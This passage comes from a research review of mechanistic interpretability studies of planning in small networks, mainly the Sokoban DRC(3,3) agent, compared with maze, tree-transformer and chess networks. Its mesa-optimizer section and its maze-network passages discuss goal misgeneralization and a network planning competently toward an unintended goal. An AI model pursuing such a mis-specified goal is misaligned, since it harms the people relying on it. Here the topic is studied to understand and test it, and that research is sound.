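The 95.3% proof relies on the fact that attention averages its inputs. If the network is right on all sequences containing only the largest number, the last number and at most one other, it must also be right on sequences that mix several smaller numbers. The program can therefore skip the mixed sequences, so it needs only about one four-millionth of the computation required to check every sequence.

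The difference between 34.9% and 70.2% comes from how the program adds two components that both depend on the same input number. The cruder method takes the worst case of each component separately, even if the two worst cases require the input to have two different values at once. The better method first moves the average effect of one component into the other, which removes most of this inconsistency.

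Among proofs of the same length, those based on better explanations also gave better guarantees. Some proofs simplify the attention pattern so that only the size of a number matters. Networks closer to that simplified pattern tended to have higher guaranteed accuracy. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) recommends compact proofs for grading mechanistic explanations produced by any method, because they favor explanations that are both accurate and simple.

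Even so, the full explanation of a nearly perfect one-layer network guaranteed only 70% accuracy. The main obstacle is that small errors accumulate. When Gross and colleagues simplified each of the matrices behind the attention pattern separately, the individual errors were small. But the program had to use the worst possible combination of these errors, so its bound on the total error was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, and the guarantee was worthless.

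This problem would be much worse in the Sokoban network. It runs nine layers in sequence before every move, or 270 layer steps over a 30-move solution, and its gates multiply one another's errors. A single wrong push can make the level unsolvable. Taufeeque and colleagues report no compact proof, although Jason Gross advised them and suggested the cache ablation.

### Running the explanation instead of the network

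A more intuitive test is to write the explanation as a program, let it play in place of the network, and count the levels it solves. The solve rate alone is not enough, because A\* also solves these levels but works quite differently. A faithful program should fail on the same levels as the network, make the same moves, pace at the start of a level, and improve when given about six thinking steps.

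Agreement between the program and the network also needs a baseline. If each solved 76.6% of medium levels independently of the other, they would still have the same result on 64% of them (0.766² + 0.234²). Some agreement beyond that would come merely from some levels being harder for both.

On larger boards, the FAR.AI team replaced only the output block with a small readout, which they fitted to the network's activations instead of deriving it from the explanation. The paper reports no replacement for the recurrent layers, where the planning happens. Nobody can write a complete program yet because the rule for switching between boxes is unknown.

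Researchers could instead test the explanation piece by piece. For example, they could replace the 1,092 kernels between box-movement channels with the idealised patterns for extending and suppressing paths, leaving the rest of the network unchanged. If the network still played well, the irregularities of the individual kernels would be mostly noise. If it played badly, those irregularities must affect its play in a way that the averages don't show.

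### The example of modular addition

The explanation for modular addition comes much closer to this standard because it is a formula. Modular addition is ordinary addition that wraps around at a fixed number, as on a 12-hour clock, where 9 + 5 = 2.

Neel Nanda, Tom Lieberum and colleagues found that a small transformer trained on this task represents each number as an angle on a circle and adds the angles. For two numbers $a$ and $b$, it can use the identity

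$$\cos(\omega(a+b)) = \cos(\omega a)\cos(\omega b) - \sin(\omega a)\sin(\omega b)$$

The frequency $\omega$ determines how far around the circle a number moves when it increases by one. The network then scores each possible answer $c$ based on $\cos(\omega(a+b-c))$, which is highest when $c$ is the correct sum.

The network uses several frequencies because a single frequency does not separate the answers well. On a 12-hour clock with steps of 30 degrees, the correct answer scores 1 and its neighbours score 0.87. If the network adds the scores from a second circle with steps of 150 degrees, the correct answer scores 2, its neighbours score 0, and the highest-scoring wrong answer scores 1.

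The explanation predicts that the network needs only a few particular frequencies. Redwood Research recounts that the researchers confirmed this by setting frequencies to zero. Removing the key frequencies greatly increased the network's errors, while removing random others had no effect.

This explanation left a gap, even though the task fits in one line of mathematics. The identity requires multiplying cosines and sines, and the formula does not describe how the network's block of ordinary neurons does this. In *Modular Addition Without Black-Boxes* (2025), Chun Hei Yip and colleagues explain the block as a form of numerical integration, with each neuron contributing a small part of the total.

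The explanation also does not apply to every network that learns the task. *The Clock and the Pizza* (Zhong et al., 2023) describes two different algorithms for modular addition in networks with different designs. This is one reason to be careful about extending the Sokoban findings beyond DRC(3,3).

Sokoban has no known formula to compare the network with, so researchers have to discover both the rule the network follows and how it carries out that rule. The network also follows the rule imperfectly, since it fails almost a quarter of medium levels.

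### More than one explanation can pass

A high score on these tests would not guarantee that an explanation is the only one possible. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux and colleagues (2025) studied networks that computed simple logical functions and were so small that they could list every candidate explanation. Several circuits reproduced the same behaviour, and one circuit could have several interpretations. Several algorithms also matched the same network under interventions, and a single algorithm could match different parts of it.

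A circuit can have two interpretations, with nothing inside it to determine which is correct. Suppose a logic gate has a high output only when both of its inputs are high. The gate computes "and" if "high" means true, but it computes "or" if "low" means true, because its output is low whenever at least one input is low.

The Sokoban channels are less ambiguous because researchers can compare them with the board. Activity in L1H17 is negative where boxes later move down, so the team could work out what its sign means. The account also has to fit both the weights and the activations, and it led the team to a repair for large boards that would not have followed from many rival explanations. But the repair does not show which version of the account is right, because it worked best when it extended beyond the path channels.

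Larger networks have the same problem. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) tests every subset of selected groups of neurons in language models from three families. Alternative explanations were common when a model's confidence in its answer was low, and less common when it was high. If the Sokoban network behaves similarly, its explanation is most likely to have alternatives on levels where two plans are almost equally strong, which may include levels where a small change flips the network's choice.

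Results also depend on how researchers run their tests. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) varies seven reasonable choices in circuit analysis and finds that the resulting circuits are not interchangeable. It also cites Miller and colleagues, who found that seemingly minor details of an ablation can strongly affect faithfulness scores. The Sokoban team made similar choices. For example, it made negative values at walls positive instead of setting them to zero, and it used an AUC threshold of 0.95 in its automatic rule for finding path channels. Repeating the experiments with other choices would show how much the percentages depend on them.

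A description can also score well on average while merging two mechanisms into one. In language models, *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) reports that a single circuit combining two mechanisms can be about as faithful as separate circuits for each. It proposes grouping the examples first, then looking for a circuit in each group. For Sokoban, one could separate levels that the network solves immediately from those that it solves only with thinking steps. The unlabelled channels might have a clearer role in the second group, since Taufeeque and colleagues suspect that these channels matter more on difficult levels.

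Some disagreements would remain even if everyone accepted the same circuit. For example, researchers could describe the activity that decides between two routes as the value the network assigns to each, or simply as a signal that grows stronger along straight squares. More measurements alone would not settle which description is right.

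## Whether the network searches, has a value function and pursues a goal

The researchers who traced the network's weights changed their description of its method between versions of their papers. Some changes reflect new evidence, and others depend on how strictly the researchers use the words "search" and "value function".

### How the claims changed

In an early version of their 2024 paper, Taufeeque and colleagues wrote that the evidence "highly suggests" an online search algorithm, meaning one that runs while the agent plays. They based this on behaviour, mainly the gains from thinking steps and the pacing. However, they concluded that their probes of the activations provided "very little evidence in favor of search". The box probe sometimes showed one plan replacing another, but they did not find two plans present at the same time or anything that scored plans.

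The team looked for separate scores for each route with a value probe, trained to reproduce the critic's estimate of the reward still to come. The probe explained 97.7% to 99.7% of the variance in that estimate when it read the whole board, depending on the layer, and 41.0% to 79.2% when it read one square at a time. If the network scored each route separately, the single-square readings might have shown different values along rival routes. The team checked by eye and found no such pattern.

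A probe that saw only each channel's average over the board did almost as well as the whole-board probe. Taufeeque and colleagues therefore suspect that both probes count the squares the agent will step on, since that number almost determines the return. If so, the network contains a total for its current plan but not for each alternative. In a later version of the paper, they report with low confidence that the network does no explicit search.

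Bush and colleagues were more confident about the Cambridge network. They reported a "strong resemblance to parallelized bidirectional search", based on plans that grew from boxes and targets at once. In some of their examples, a longer route replaced a short one that turned out to be blocked. In others, a box's route switched to a different target. They described this evidence as qualitative.

To test whether the plans guide behaviour, they built 200 levels where the agent could walk to the boxes by a short or a long route, and another 200 where a box had a short and a long route to a target. The agent normally took the short route. The team then edited the activations to mark the short route as unused and to point the agent or box along the long one. Edits to the top layer succeeded in 98.8% of the walking levels and 80.6% of the box levels, while random edits of similar size succeeded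 in 27.8% and 4.1%. These results show that the agent follows its plan, but an agent that planned only one route, without comparing it with another, would respond to the edits in the same way.

The FAR.AI team's June 2025 paper had both "learned search" and "value function" in its title. By then, Taufeeque and colleagues had found two complete routes in the hidden state at once, and kernels through which one suppressed the other, evidence they had lacked in 2024. The earlier probes may have missed this because the team trained them to predict the moves the agent went on to make, and so to ignore the routes it rejected. The team also left the first five steps of each level out of the training data, and in the level with two routes the agent had settled on one by the second move.

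The comparison with classical planning came late in the work. Taufeeque et al. write in their acknowledgements that they noticed it only because a colleague, Chris Cundy, insisted that the paper needed a short takeaway. The classical terms are therefore an interpretation of a mechanism they had already found, not a hypothesis they set out to test.

The ICLR 2026 version has neither term in its title, and its abstract calls the algorithm "planning-like". The body still refers to bidirectional search and a learned value function, so the change is mostly in emphasis.

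### Comparison with known algorithms

An appendix to the 2025 paper lists the parts of several search algorithms, including A\* and Monte Carlo tree search. AlphaZero and MuZero use Monte Carlo tree search, which repeatedly follows a line of play through a tree of positions, estimates the value of the position it reaches, and passes that estimate back to the earlier moves in the line.

A wave-spreading path finder is a simpler algorithm and also a useful comparison. It marks the squares next to the start with 1, the unmarked squares next to those with 2, and so on until it reaches the target. It then follows the falling numbers back to the start. Engineers have used this method since the 1960s to route wires on circuit boards.

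| | A\* | Monte Carlo tree search | Wave-spreading path finder | Sokoban network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State | Whole board | Whole board, or a learned summary of it | One square | A direction on one square |
| Transition model | Rules of the game | Rules, or a learned model | Which squares are neighbours | Plan extension kernels |
| What it extends next | The position with the lowest sum of moves made and estimated moves left | The line with the best mix of estimated value and novelty | Every square at the edge of the wave | Every active square, most strongly straight ahead |
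| What decides the plan | Length of the complete plan | Values passed back from the positions reached | First contact with the target | Strength of activity, usually greatest on the route that connects first |
| What it stores | Positions still to examine | A tree of positions | One distance per square | Activity per square and direction |

The network most resembles the wave-spreading path finder. Both work on squares instead of whole boards, extend from many squares at once, and keep no list of complete plans. But a wave enters every open square it can reach, while the network's paths tend to run straight and often grow towards boxes and targets. The network can also erase a path after drawing it, which a wave-spreading path finder never needs to do.

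Computer scientists call the wave-spreading method breadth-first search, so the network searches for routes in the ordinary textbook sense. On the two-route level, it also partly meets the stricter FAR.AI definition, because it generates two candidates and keeps one. How closely it meets that definition depends on whether the activity that determines which one it keeps counts as evaluating their outcomes.

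Extra thinking steps can make the network's plan worse because it keeps no list of plans. Taufeeque and colleagues (2024) report that with six thinking steps, the network newly solved 6.87% of levels, but failed 2.23% that it had solved without them and solved another 5.26% with a lower return. A program that stores its best complete plan replaces it only when another plan scores higher. The network overwrites its previous plan with each revision, so it can't return to the old plan if the new one is worse. This is not decisive evidence against search, since a program with a poor scoring rule can also replace a good plan with a bad one.

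### Separate routes for each box

The network differs most from A\* and Monte Carlo tree search in what it treats as a state. Four identical boxes can be arranged in 635,376 ways in an 8×8 area without inner walls, and the agent can stand on any of the 60 remaining squares, which gives about 38 million positions. A map with one entry for each square and direction needs only 256 entries, or 512 with separate short-term and long-term plans. Planning with this map takes much less computation, but the map doesn't show what the whole board will look like after a series of pushes.

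This can go wrong, as it does on one medium level where the agent pushes a box onto a target, removes it, puts a second box on the same target, and keeps swapping the two indefinitely. Each box's route is sensible on its own, but the two routes can't both succeed. Taufeeque and colleagues compare this failure to Sussman's anomaly, a problem described in 1973 that planners can't solve by working on one subgoal at a time. A search over whole boards could detect that a position had come up before and try something else.

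The team says such failures are rare and that the network usually handles dependencies between boxes. It must have some way of doing this, since it solves most medium levels. A probe in the 2024 paper predicts which box the agent will move next, so the activations contain at least some information about the order of pushes. But nobody has shown that the network compares different orders.

The evidence supports the claim that the network searches for box routes, but not yet the claim that it searches through solutions to the whole level. The difference matters because an ordinary program can easily find a route for one box on a small board, and much of Sokoban's difficulty comes from how the boxes interfere with one another.

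### Whether activity in the path channels is a value

The network's critic is a value function in the usual sense, because it estimates future reward, but the agent doesn't use that estimate to choose its moves. The dispute is about the path channels, which do affect those moves.

The best argument for calling their activity a value function is that the network uses it in many of the same ways. Negative activity from a wall spreads back along a path, much as a search algorithm passes a bad result back to the moves that led to it. When two directions compete on a square, the stronger one wins. Taufeeque and colleagues add that any rule of thumb can influence the plan by raising or lowering a path's activity, just as a program might adjust a plan's score.

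However, the same activity also represents the plan, so high activity can mean either that a route is good or that the network has already chosen it. In the two-route level, both routes were equally good, but the network chose "down" because the kernels for that direction were slightly stronger. An accurate value function would have given both routes the same score.

The path channels are closer to a Q function, which gives the expected return for each action in each state. They have a similar layout, with a number for each direction on each square. But a Q function also gives values to the actions the agent rejects, whereas the winner-takes-all mechanism pushes the rejected directions close to zero, whatever they would have been worth. The channels therefore resemble a value function most before the mechanism has settled on a direction, and afterwards look more like a policy, which specifies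 the action to take.

#### A 13-square route against a 7-square one

The experiment with two partly drawn routes helps show what the activity measures. The routes were 13 and 7 squares long, and when each was missing two squares, the network chose the longer one. When Taufeeque and colleagues left three squares missing from the long route and two from the short one, the network chose the short route.

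A system that compared the routes by expected return should have chosen the short route both times. If each square takes one step, the long route incurs 0.6 more in step penalties. If this was the last box, discounting would increase the difference to about 2 points. Removing one more square from the long route reversed the choice, even though it changed neither route's length.

The network normally chooses the shorter route because it connects first. If a path grows by one square at each end per tick, a 7-square route is complete after four ticks and a 13-square route after seven. The experiment removed this advantage by drawing most of both routes in advance. Taufeeque and colleagues conclude that the values in the path channels don't capture plan length, and that the preference for shorter paths lies entirely in the extension kernels.

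The same is true of the weaker turning kernels. When a box turns a corner, the agent has to walk at least two extra steps to get behind it again. The kernels favour straight routes without calculating those extra steps.

The experiment used only one level and a hidden state that the network would be unlikely to reach by itself. The team attributes the long route's higher activity to the straight extension kernels, so the shape of the last few squares may have mattered more than the total length. Repeating the test with the shapes swapped would distinguish the effects of shape and length. A wave-spreading path finder could also return the longer route if someone drew most of both routes before it started, so the result is evidence against an explicit comparison of lengths but not against search in the broader sense.

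The network can also abandon a poor route that researchers impose on it. In a nearly empty level from the 2024 paper, the team used the box probe to dictate the first four steps. When they stopped, the agent switched to a shorter route. This could mean that the network compares routes by length, but it would also happen if a shorter route had grown from the box's new position and connected first.

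A level with an unusually long detour could distinguish between these explanations, with no need to edit the hidden state. Suppose one route takes 6 pushes and a 12-step walk round a wall to get behind the box, for a total of 18 steps, while the other takes 10 pushes and a 2-step walk, for a total of 12. If the speed of path growth determines the choice, the network should take the first route, because the kernels between box channels don't depend on the agent's walk. If the network compares expected returns, it should take the second, at least when it has enough time to compute.

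### The mesa-optimizer claim

In their 2025 paper and its ICLR version, Taufeeque and colleagues claim to have found an agentic mesa-optimizer. They cite the network's planning process and its learned value function. They also mention an earlier candidate from Oswald and colleagues, who argued that transformers perform linear regression on the examples in their input and so optimize the regression error. Taufeeque and colleagues consider that candidate "hardly agentic", whereas the Sokoban network acts over many steps to bring about a particular result.

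Whether the network is a mesa-optimizer depends on the definition. The FAR.AI papers describe mesa-optimizers as AI systems that have learned to pursue goals through internal reasoning. The network fits this description well because it forms routes that bring boxes to targets, revises those routes when they fail, and acts on them.

The original definition by Hubinger and colleagues is stricter because it also requires the system to represent its objective explicitly. The network searches for routes, but it is much less clear that it represents an objective. Its entity channels only record where the targets are. The targets function as goals because some filters start paths there and other weights stop paths from going further. The network doesn't represent its preference for short routes as a criterion.

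In the June abstract of the 2025 paper, Taufeeque and colleagues also call the path activity "analogous" to a value function, but in the passage on mesa-optimizers they refer to the network's "learned value function" without that qualification. The analogy is enough to explain how the mechanism works. To meet the stricter definition, the activity would have to score routes against an objective, and the longer-path experiment makes that harder to argue.

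The network always tries to put boxes on targets, wherever the targets are. Having only this one type of goal is a weak objection to calling it an optimizer, because a chess program that can only play for checkmate is still an optimizer. A more serious objection is that nobody has shown that the goal is separate from the planning. In A\*, a programmer can replace the test for a solved level without changing the rest of the program. In the Sokoban network, the weights that make targets into goals may be too entangled with the weights that find routes to be changed separately.

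Whether the goal and the planner are separate matters for the safety question that motivated the research. If they are, a network could plan competently towards the wrong result, whereas if they are entangled, whatever disrupts the goal is more likely to disrupt the planning too. Taufeeque and colleagues call the difference they found between the path values and the training reward benign. This is true on ordinary levels, because the paths that grow fast are usually also short. In the edited level, the two criteria lead to different choices, much as aiming for doors and aiming for red objects do in a maze with blue doors.

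Researchers could test for a separate goal by erasing a target from the network's activations and writing it onto an empty square. They would have to edit both the entity channels and the signal from the encoder, which reintroduces the real target at every tick. If the agent then pushed a box to the false target, this would show that the network has a variable for where boxes should go, but not that the type of goal could change.

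Retraining part of the network would test that more directly. Researchers could freeze the kernels between path channels and retrain only the weights that connect the board and the entity channels to the path channels, for a different goal such as leaving every box against a wall. They would train a network with random frozen kernels in the same way for comparison. If the original kernels let the network learn the new goal much faster and plan routes towards it, the planner could serve more than one goal, and the case for a mesa-optimizer in the stricter sense would be much stronger. If the original kernels gave no advantage, the network would look more like a specialised Sokoban route finder with its goal built into how it finds routes.

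## What other small networks do when they plan

The FAR.AI network represents its plan on a map of the board and extends it from boxes and targets at the same time. Negative values spread back from dead ends, and competing directions suppress one another. These features could come from Sokoban, from the DRC design, or from something more general about planning with a limited number of layers. Other networks help separate these causes because they play different games, lack a memory or have no grid. The evidence about them is uneven, since some researchers tested a whole algorithm by intervention and others only observed a network's output.

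### Sokoban networks of other designs

Taufeeque and colleagues repeated some of their 2024 experiments on the smaller DRC(1,1). Most of its 0.99 million parameters are in the output block, and its single recurrent layer has only about 149,000. If plans grow in DRC(1,1) as they do in the FAR.AI network, each end of a plan can grow by only one square per move, instead of up to nine, so DRC(1,1) should have trouble with distant pushes.

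The probe results are consistent with this. The box-direction probe predicts DRC(1,1)'s next few pushes well, but it predicts distant pushes less accurately than it does for DRC(3,3). Its overall F1 for DRC(1,1) is 72.3% in the paper's text and 60% in a figure caption, both below the 84% in the caption for DRC(3,3). Thinking steps improve the plan in both networks. The levels that need more thinking steps have longer optimal solutions in DRC(3,3) but not in DRC(1,1), so extra steps don't seem to help DRC(1,1) solve longer levels. Training may explain part of the difference, because the team's DRC(1,1) learned less stably than DeepMind's.

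Bush and colleagues trained DRC(1,9) and DRC(9,1), the other two arrangements of nine layers per move, for 100 million steps each. DRC(1,9) solved 84.9% of unseen levels. Five thinking steps let it solve only another 0.8% of medium levels, which is weak evidence of planning. DRC(9,1) solved 94.2% of unseen levels, and another 5.3% of medium levels when given the thinking steps. In both networks, probes could read future moves square by square, and adding a probe's weights for a chosen move to the activations on a square could steer the agent onto a longer route.

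In DRC(9,1), the probes decode box pushes reliably only in layers 6 to 8, and agent moves only in layers 8 and 9. Edits to the box's route worked much better at layer 6 than at layer 8, although the probe was slightly more accurate at layer 8. Bush and colleagues suggest that several layers represent the box plan but only layer 6 can change it, with later layers computing the agent's moves. The layer where a probe decodes a plan most accurately may therefore not be the one that controls behaviour.

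#### Planning without a memory

A memoryless ResNet is a stronger test of whether planning needs recurrence. The FAR.AI team's ResNet has nine blocks of convolutional layers. A box-direction probe on all the blocks at once reached an F1 of 84.5%, close to the result for DRC(3,3), and predicted moves 50 steps ahead with 80% accuracy. Probes on single layers reached at most 63.9%, so different layers probably hold different parts of the plan. The plan did not improve during the game, as expected for a network that has to rebuild it before every move.

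The 2024 paper contradicts itself about which of its findings hold for the ResNet. The main text says that only Finding 3, the pacing result, holds. That must be a faulty cross-reference, because Appendix B says that the ResNet cannot pace to gain time and that only Finding 1 holds, which is that the network causally represents its plan. The appendix doesn't fully support Finding 1 either, since it reports probe scores for the ResNet but no interventions. The scores show that the ResNet's activations predict its moves, which meets only half of the team's definition of causally representing a plan.

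Bush and colleagues intervened on their own 24-block ResNet, trained for 250 million steps. They steered it onto longer routes by adding the probes' weights to its activations, which worked best at the first layer. The probes for box pushes improved up to about layer 10, and those for agent moves up to about layer 16. They infer that the network plans the boxes' routes before the agent's, the same order as in the FAR.AI network.

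They also plotted the ResNet's plan layer by layer on four levels. Paths grew from both boxes and targets. In one level, the plan sent two boxes to the same target until a later layer redirected one of them. The network had a working plan by the tenth layer in two of the four levels. Four levels are too few to tell how common this is, but they suggest that successive layers can do what successive ticks do in DRC(3,3). Nobody has checked whether the ResNet's weights contain anything like plan extension kernels.

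### The same design in another game

Bush and colleagues varied the game instead, training a DRC(3,3) on Mini PacMan for 250 million steps. The agent eats food in a 13×13 maze while ghosts chase it. After reaching a power pill, it can eat the ghosts for 20 turns. When all the food is gone, more food and new ghosts appear.

Bush and colleagues had little success using probes to predict the agent's next visit to each square, however far in the future. The probes worked better when they only had to predict the next 16 moves. Reading a 3×3 patch instead of a single square greatly improved predictions of a visit's direction, but only slightly improved predictions of whether a visit would happen. The network may store only which squares it will visit, or it may spread the direction of each visit over neighbouring squares.

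The decoded squares usually formed connected paths, often ending at a pill or an edible ghost, and large parts of the plan changed during play. These plans were shorter than those in Sokoban, which extend to the end of the level. Shorter plans suit a game in which moving ghosts would soon make a long route useless, so plan length seems to depend on the game as well as the network's design. Bush and colleagues describe these results as very preliminary and report no interventions, so the paths may only correlate with whatever the network plans.

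### Filling in dead ends

FAR.AI's research on planning began in February 2023 with a recurrent convolutional network that solves mazes. It learned from pictures of mazes with the correct path marked, not by trial and error. During training, it ran for a random number of iterations before being scored, which favored algorithms that produce a usable answer quickly. After training on 9×9 mazes, it could solve a 33×33 one.

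Plots of its output over 40 iterations suggest the following algorithm:

1. Give the start and the goal positive values. Give negative values to dead ends, which are open squares with walls on three of their four sides.
2. Spread both kinds of value along the corridors.
3. At a junction, wait until values have arrived along all but one of the corridors.
4. Make the junction positive if any of those values is positive and negative if they are all negative, then continue along the remaining corridor.

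This method is usually called dead-end filling. It resembles how FAR.AI's Sokoban network backs out of a dead end, because in both a negative value travels from the closed end towards the last junction. But the maze network marks dead ends at the start, while the Sokoban network usually draws a path into one before erasing it. The evidence for the maze algorithm is also much weaker, because it comes from watching the network's output and not from examining its weights or running interventions.

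Dead-end filling works because these mazes have no loops, so exactly one route connects any two squares. If a corridor led into a loop, the filling would stop at the junction, because both arms of the loop would remain unfilled. A network that used this rule could solve loop-free mazes of any size and still fail on a small maze with one loop.

A network that solves larger mazes than it was trained on has not necessarily learned a general method. In *On Logical Extrapolation for Mazes with Recurrent and Implicit Networks*, Knutson, Chyba Rabeendran and colleagues (2024) examined the claim that such networks learn an algorithm that scales to harder problems and converges to the solution. They tested recurrent networks and implicit networks, whose answer is a state that further iterations would not change. Training on more varied mazes removed some failures but did not help the networks solve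 mazes harder than those in training. They also found goal misgeneralization, in which a network competently pursues a goal that its designers did not intend.

They suggest studying how a network's state changes over the iterations, as well as whether its final answer is right. For example, the FAR.AI team found their repair for large Sokoban boards by seeing paths fade in the activations.

### A goal without a known route

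Researchers can edit the goal of another maze network, but they have not found a stored route in it. *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) studied a reinforcement-learning network with 15 convolutional layers and 3.5 million parameters. The network earned a reward for reaching a piece of cheese, which was always in the top-right 5×5 squares during training. When the cheese was elsewhere, the agent sometimes went to it and sometimes headed for the top-right corner.

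Of the 128 channels about halfway through the network, Mini and colleagues found 11 that track the cheese. They tested these channels by replacing their activations with activations from other mazes, at the square where the routes to the cheese and the corner split. Across 200 mazes, the most likely move changed in 40% of cases when the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, but in only 11% when it was in the same place. The channels therefore affect behaviour mainly, but not entirely, through the position of the cheese.

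Mini and colleagues could redirect the agent by changing just one of the 32,768 activations at that layer. When they set one position in channel 55 to +5.5, the agent often went to the corresponding part of the maze and ignored the real cheese. They measured success by the average probability of each move on the direct path to the chosen square. On 13×13 mazes, this was 0.647 when they edited channel 55 alone and 0.695 when they edited all 11 channels. Moving the real cheese worked better than either edit, so the network must have other ways of tracking it.

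This resembles the test proposed above, which would move a target within the Sokoban network's activations. The maze result shows that a trained network can store its goal's position in a form that researchers can change, with the rest of the network still steering towards the changed position. It does not show that the network would pursue a different kind of goal equally well.

The network also doesn't seem to compare routes when it chooses between cheese and corner. The straight-line distance to the cheese helped predict the choice even after Mini and colleagues had accounted for the number of steps. An agent that compared routes would have no use for a distance that ignores walls. But Mini and colleagues did not look for a stored route, so how the network finds its way through the corridors remains unknown.

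### Climbing a tree from the goal

All these networks use convolution on a grid. *A Mechanistic Analysis of a Transformer* (Brinkmann, Sheshadri and colleagues, 2024) studied planning with neither convolution nor a grid. A transformer holds a list of numbers at each position in its input, and its attention heads copy information from one position to another, however far apart. The transformer in this study had six layers, one head per layer and 1.2 million parameters, about as many as DRC(3,3).

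The input listed the connections of a 16-node tree in shuffled order, followed by a goal and the root. The network had to output the path from the root to the goal, one node at a time. After training on 150,000 trees, it output the entire correct path for 99.7% of 15,000 new ones.

Although the output runs from root to goal, the network works mainly in the opposite direction:

1. The first layer combines the two ends of each connection at one position, so that the position for a node also contains its parent.
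2. It copies the goal to the last position in the input, where the network will produce its next output.
3. In each later layer, the attention head finds the node it has just reached, looks up that node's parent and copies the parent to the last position.

Five layers remain after the first, so the network can climb at most five levels. Starting from the goal makes the task easier because every node has only one parent, so the path to the root has no forks or dead ends. A search from the root would have to choose a branch at each fork.

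Brinkmann and colleagues tested this account with causal scrubbing, replacing each head's output with its output on another tree that had the same node at the relevant distance above the goal. Performance stayed close to 100% of the original for paths of up to five steps. On longer paths, the account still fit the first four layers but not the last two, where replacing the outputs led to confident mistakes.

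On these longer paths, the network also climbs from other nodes in parallel. It stores the resulting pieces at positions whose original content it no longer needs, then joins pieces that overlap. Brinkmann and colleagues call these positions register tokens. A probe could read the stored pieces with an F1 of 92.8%. Replacing them had no effect on paths of up to four steps, almost none on five-step paths, and a large effect on longer ones.

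If the pieces are not enough, the last two layers fall back on a rule of thumb that favours children of the current node that have children of their own. Each connection raises the parent's score and lowers the child's, except that the network leaves out connections from the current node. The scores of the current node's children are therefore not lowered, and those with children of their own score higher. The rule doesn't search for the goal, but it often gives the right answer because the next node on a long path is rarely a leaf.

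#### How depth limits the number of steps

Joining pieces should let a transformer cover more steps than it has layers, and *Limit Analysis for Symbolic Multi-step Reasoning Tasks* (2025) calculates how many. In a network with $L$ layers, the order of the facts in the input starts to matter at $2^{L-1}$ steps, and the network should fail beyond $(3^{L-1}-1)/2$ steps. For three layers, both numbers are 4. A trained three-layer network solved all three-step problems, 46.1% of four-step problems and 25.1% of five-step problems.

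If the network climbed only one step in each layer after the first, it would cover just two steps, so it must combine longer pieces. For four-step problems, the paper singles out inputs in which the third fact comes after both the second and the fourth, which is true of a third of random orderings. If the network solves those and guesses on the rest, its accuracy should be somewhat above one third.

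The limit applies to the network's internal steps. *Multi-head Transformers Provably Learn Symbolic Multi-step Reasoning via Gradient Descent* (2025) proves that a one-layer transformer can find paths in trees if it writes out intermediate steps and reads them back. It can work from goal to root, or from root to goal in two stages. In the two-stage case, some heads follow the path and others control the change of stage. Written steps give a shallow network more sequential computation, as thinking steps do for DRC(3,3).

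### Future moves in chess

Leela Chess Zero is a chess program that normally combines a network with a tree search. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) studied the part of the network that proposes moves, without the tree search. The network is a transformer, much larger than DRC(3,3), with one input position for each square of the board.

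Jenner and colleagues chose tactical chess puzzles with a single best line of play that are hard to judge without thinking ahead. Replacing activations with ones from another position had unusually large effects on the network's choice when the activations were on the squares of future moves. Some attention heads carried information from the squares of later moves to those of earlier ones, and others carried it in the opposite direction. A probe could predict the best move two turns ahead with 92% accuracy. Because the puzzles were selected as positions where look-ahead was most likely, these results show that the network looks ahead, but not how often.

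Cruz (2025) extended the range to seven moves ahead in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* and found similar mechanisms at different distances. The amount of look-ahead varied greatly between positions. Cruz also found evidence that the network considers several lines of play, which is closer to search than following one line. Showing that it searches in the FAR.AI sense would still require finding how it evaluates those lines and selects one.

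Even a correct line does not always determine the move. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) repeats the tests of Jenner and colleagues on puzzles whose solutions the network "forgets" on the way to its final output. It concludes that look-ahead still operates on these puzzles but learned preferences for other moves override it. Decoding only the planned line would therefore give the wrong prediction of the network's move in these positions.

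### Which features recur

The most widespread feature is that plans grow from several starting points. This happens in both Sokoban designs, in the dead-end-filling network and in the tree transformer, which has no convolution and no grid. A likely reason is that all these networks can do many calculations at once but only a limited number in sequence, so building pieces in parallel and joining them saves time. Brinkmann and colleagues suggest that transformers may tend towards highly parallel strategies for search and planning. Several networks also use rules of thumb alongside planning, such as the tree transformer's preference for non-leaf nodes and the preferences that override look-ahead in Leela.

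Other features of the Sokoban algorithm follow from convolution on a grid. Kernels that link nearby squares make it natural to store a plan as a map and extend it one square at a time, using the same rule everywhere. A transformer's attention heads can link any two positions, so in the tree network one layer covers one connection, wherever that connection appears in the input. Leela also stores information about future moves on the squares involved, but it only partly learned to do this, because its designers gave it one position per square.

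The evidence that negative values travel back from dead ends comes from two convolutional networks, and researchers have tested it by intervention only in Sokoban. The tree transformer doesn't need this signal when it climbs from the goal. Researchers haven't found a winner-takes-all mechanism in any other network here, but most of these studies could not have found one, because a tree or a loop-free maze contains only one route. Chess would be a better place to look, since a position often has several good lines to choose between.

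| Network | Where the plan is stored | Direction of growth | How it handles dead ends | Depth reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sokoban DRC(3,3) | Path channels, by square and direction | From boxes and targets | Negative values travel back along the path | Box moves about 50 steps ahead |
| Sokoban DRC(1,1) | Hidden and cell states, by square | Not established | Not established | Weaker than DRC(3,3) on distant moves |
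| Sokoban ResNets | Activations of successive layers | From boxes and targets, in a few examples | Later layers redraw the route, in a few examples | Moves 50 steps ahead, with 80% accuracy |
| Mini PacMan DRC(3,3) | Cell state, on or near the squares of the path | Not established | Not established | Probes covered 16 steps |
| Dead-end-filling maze network | Output value of each square | From start, goal and dead ends | Marks them negative and fills the corridors behind them | A 33×33 maze after training on 9×9 |
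| Maze policy network | No route found; 11 channels track the cheese | Not established | Not established | Not established |
| Tree transformer | Last position and register tokens | From the goal, and from other nodes in parallel | Avoids them by climbing towards the root | Five steps by climbing, more by joining pieces |
| Leela's policy network | Squares of future moves | Information moves both forward and backward in time | Not established | Up to seven moves |

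## Turning the findings into hypotheses about language models

Taufeeque and colleagues describe the Sokoban network in terms of squares, directions and kernels, which language models don't have. To test whether a language model plans in a similar way, a researcher first has to restate each mechanism without the grid and decide what its counterpart would be in a system that handles text. The restated mechanism must then predict the result of some intervention, so that an experiment could show it to be wrong.

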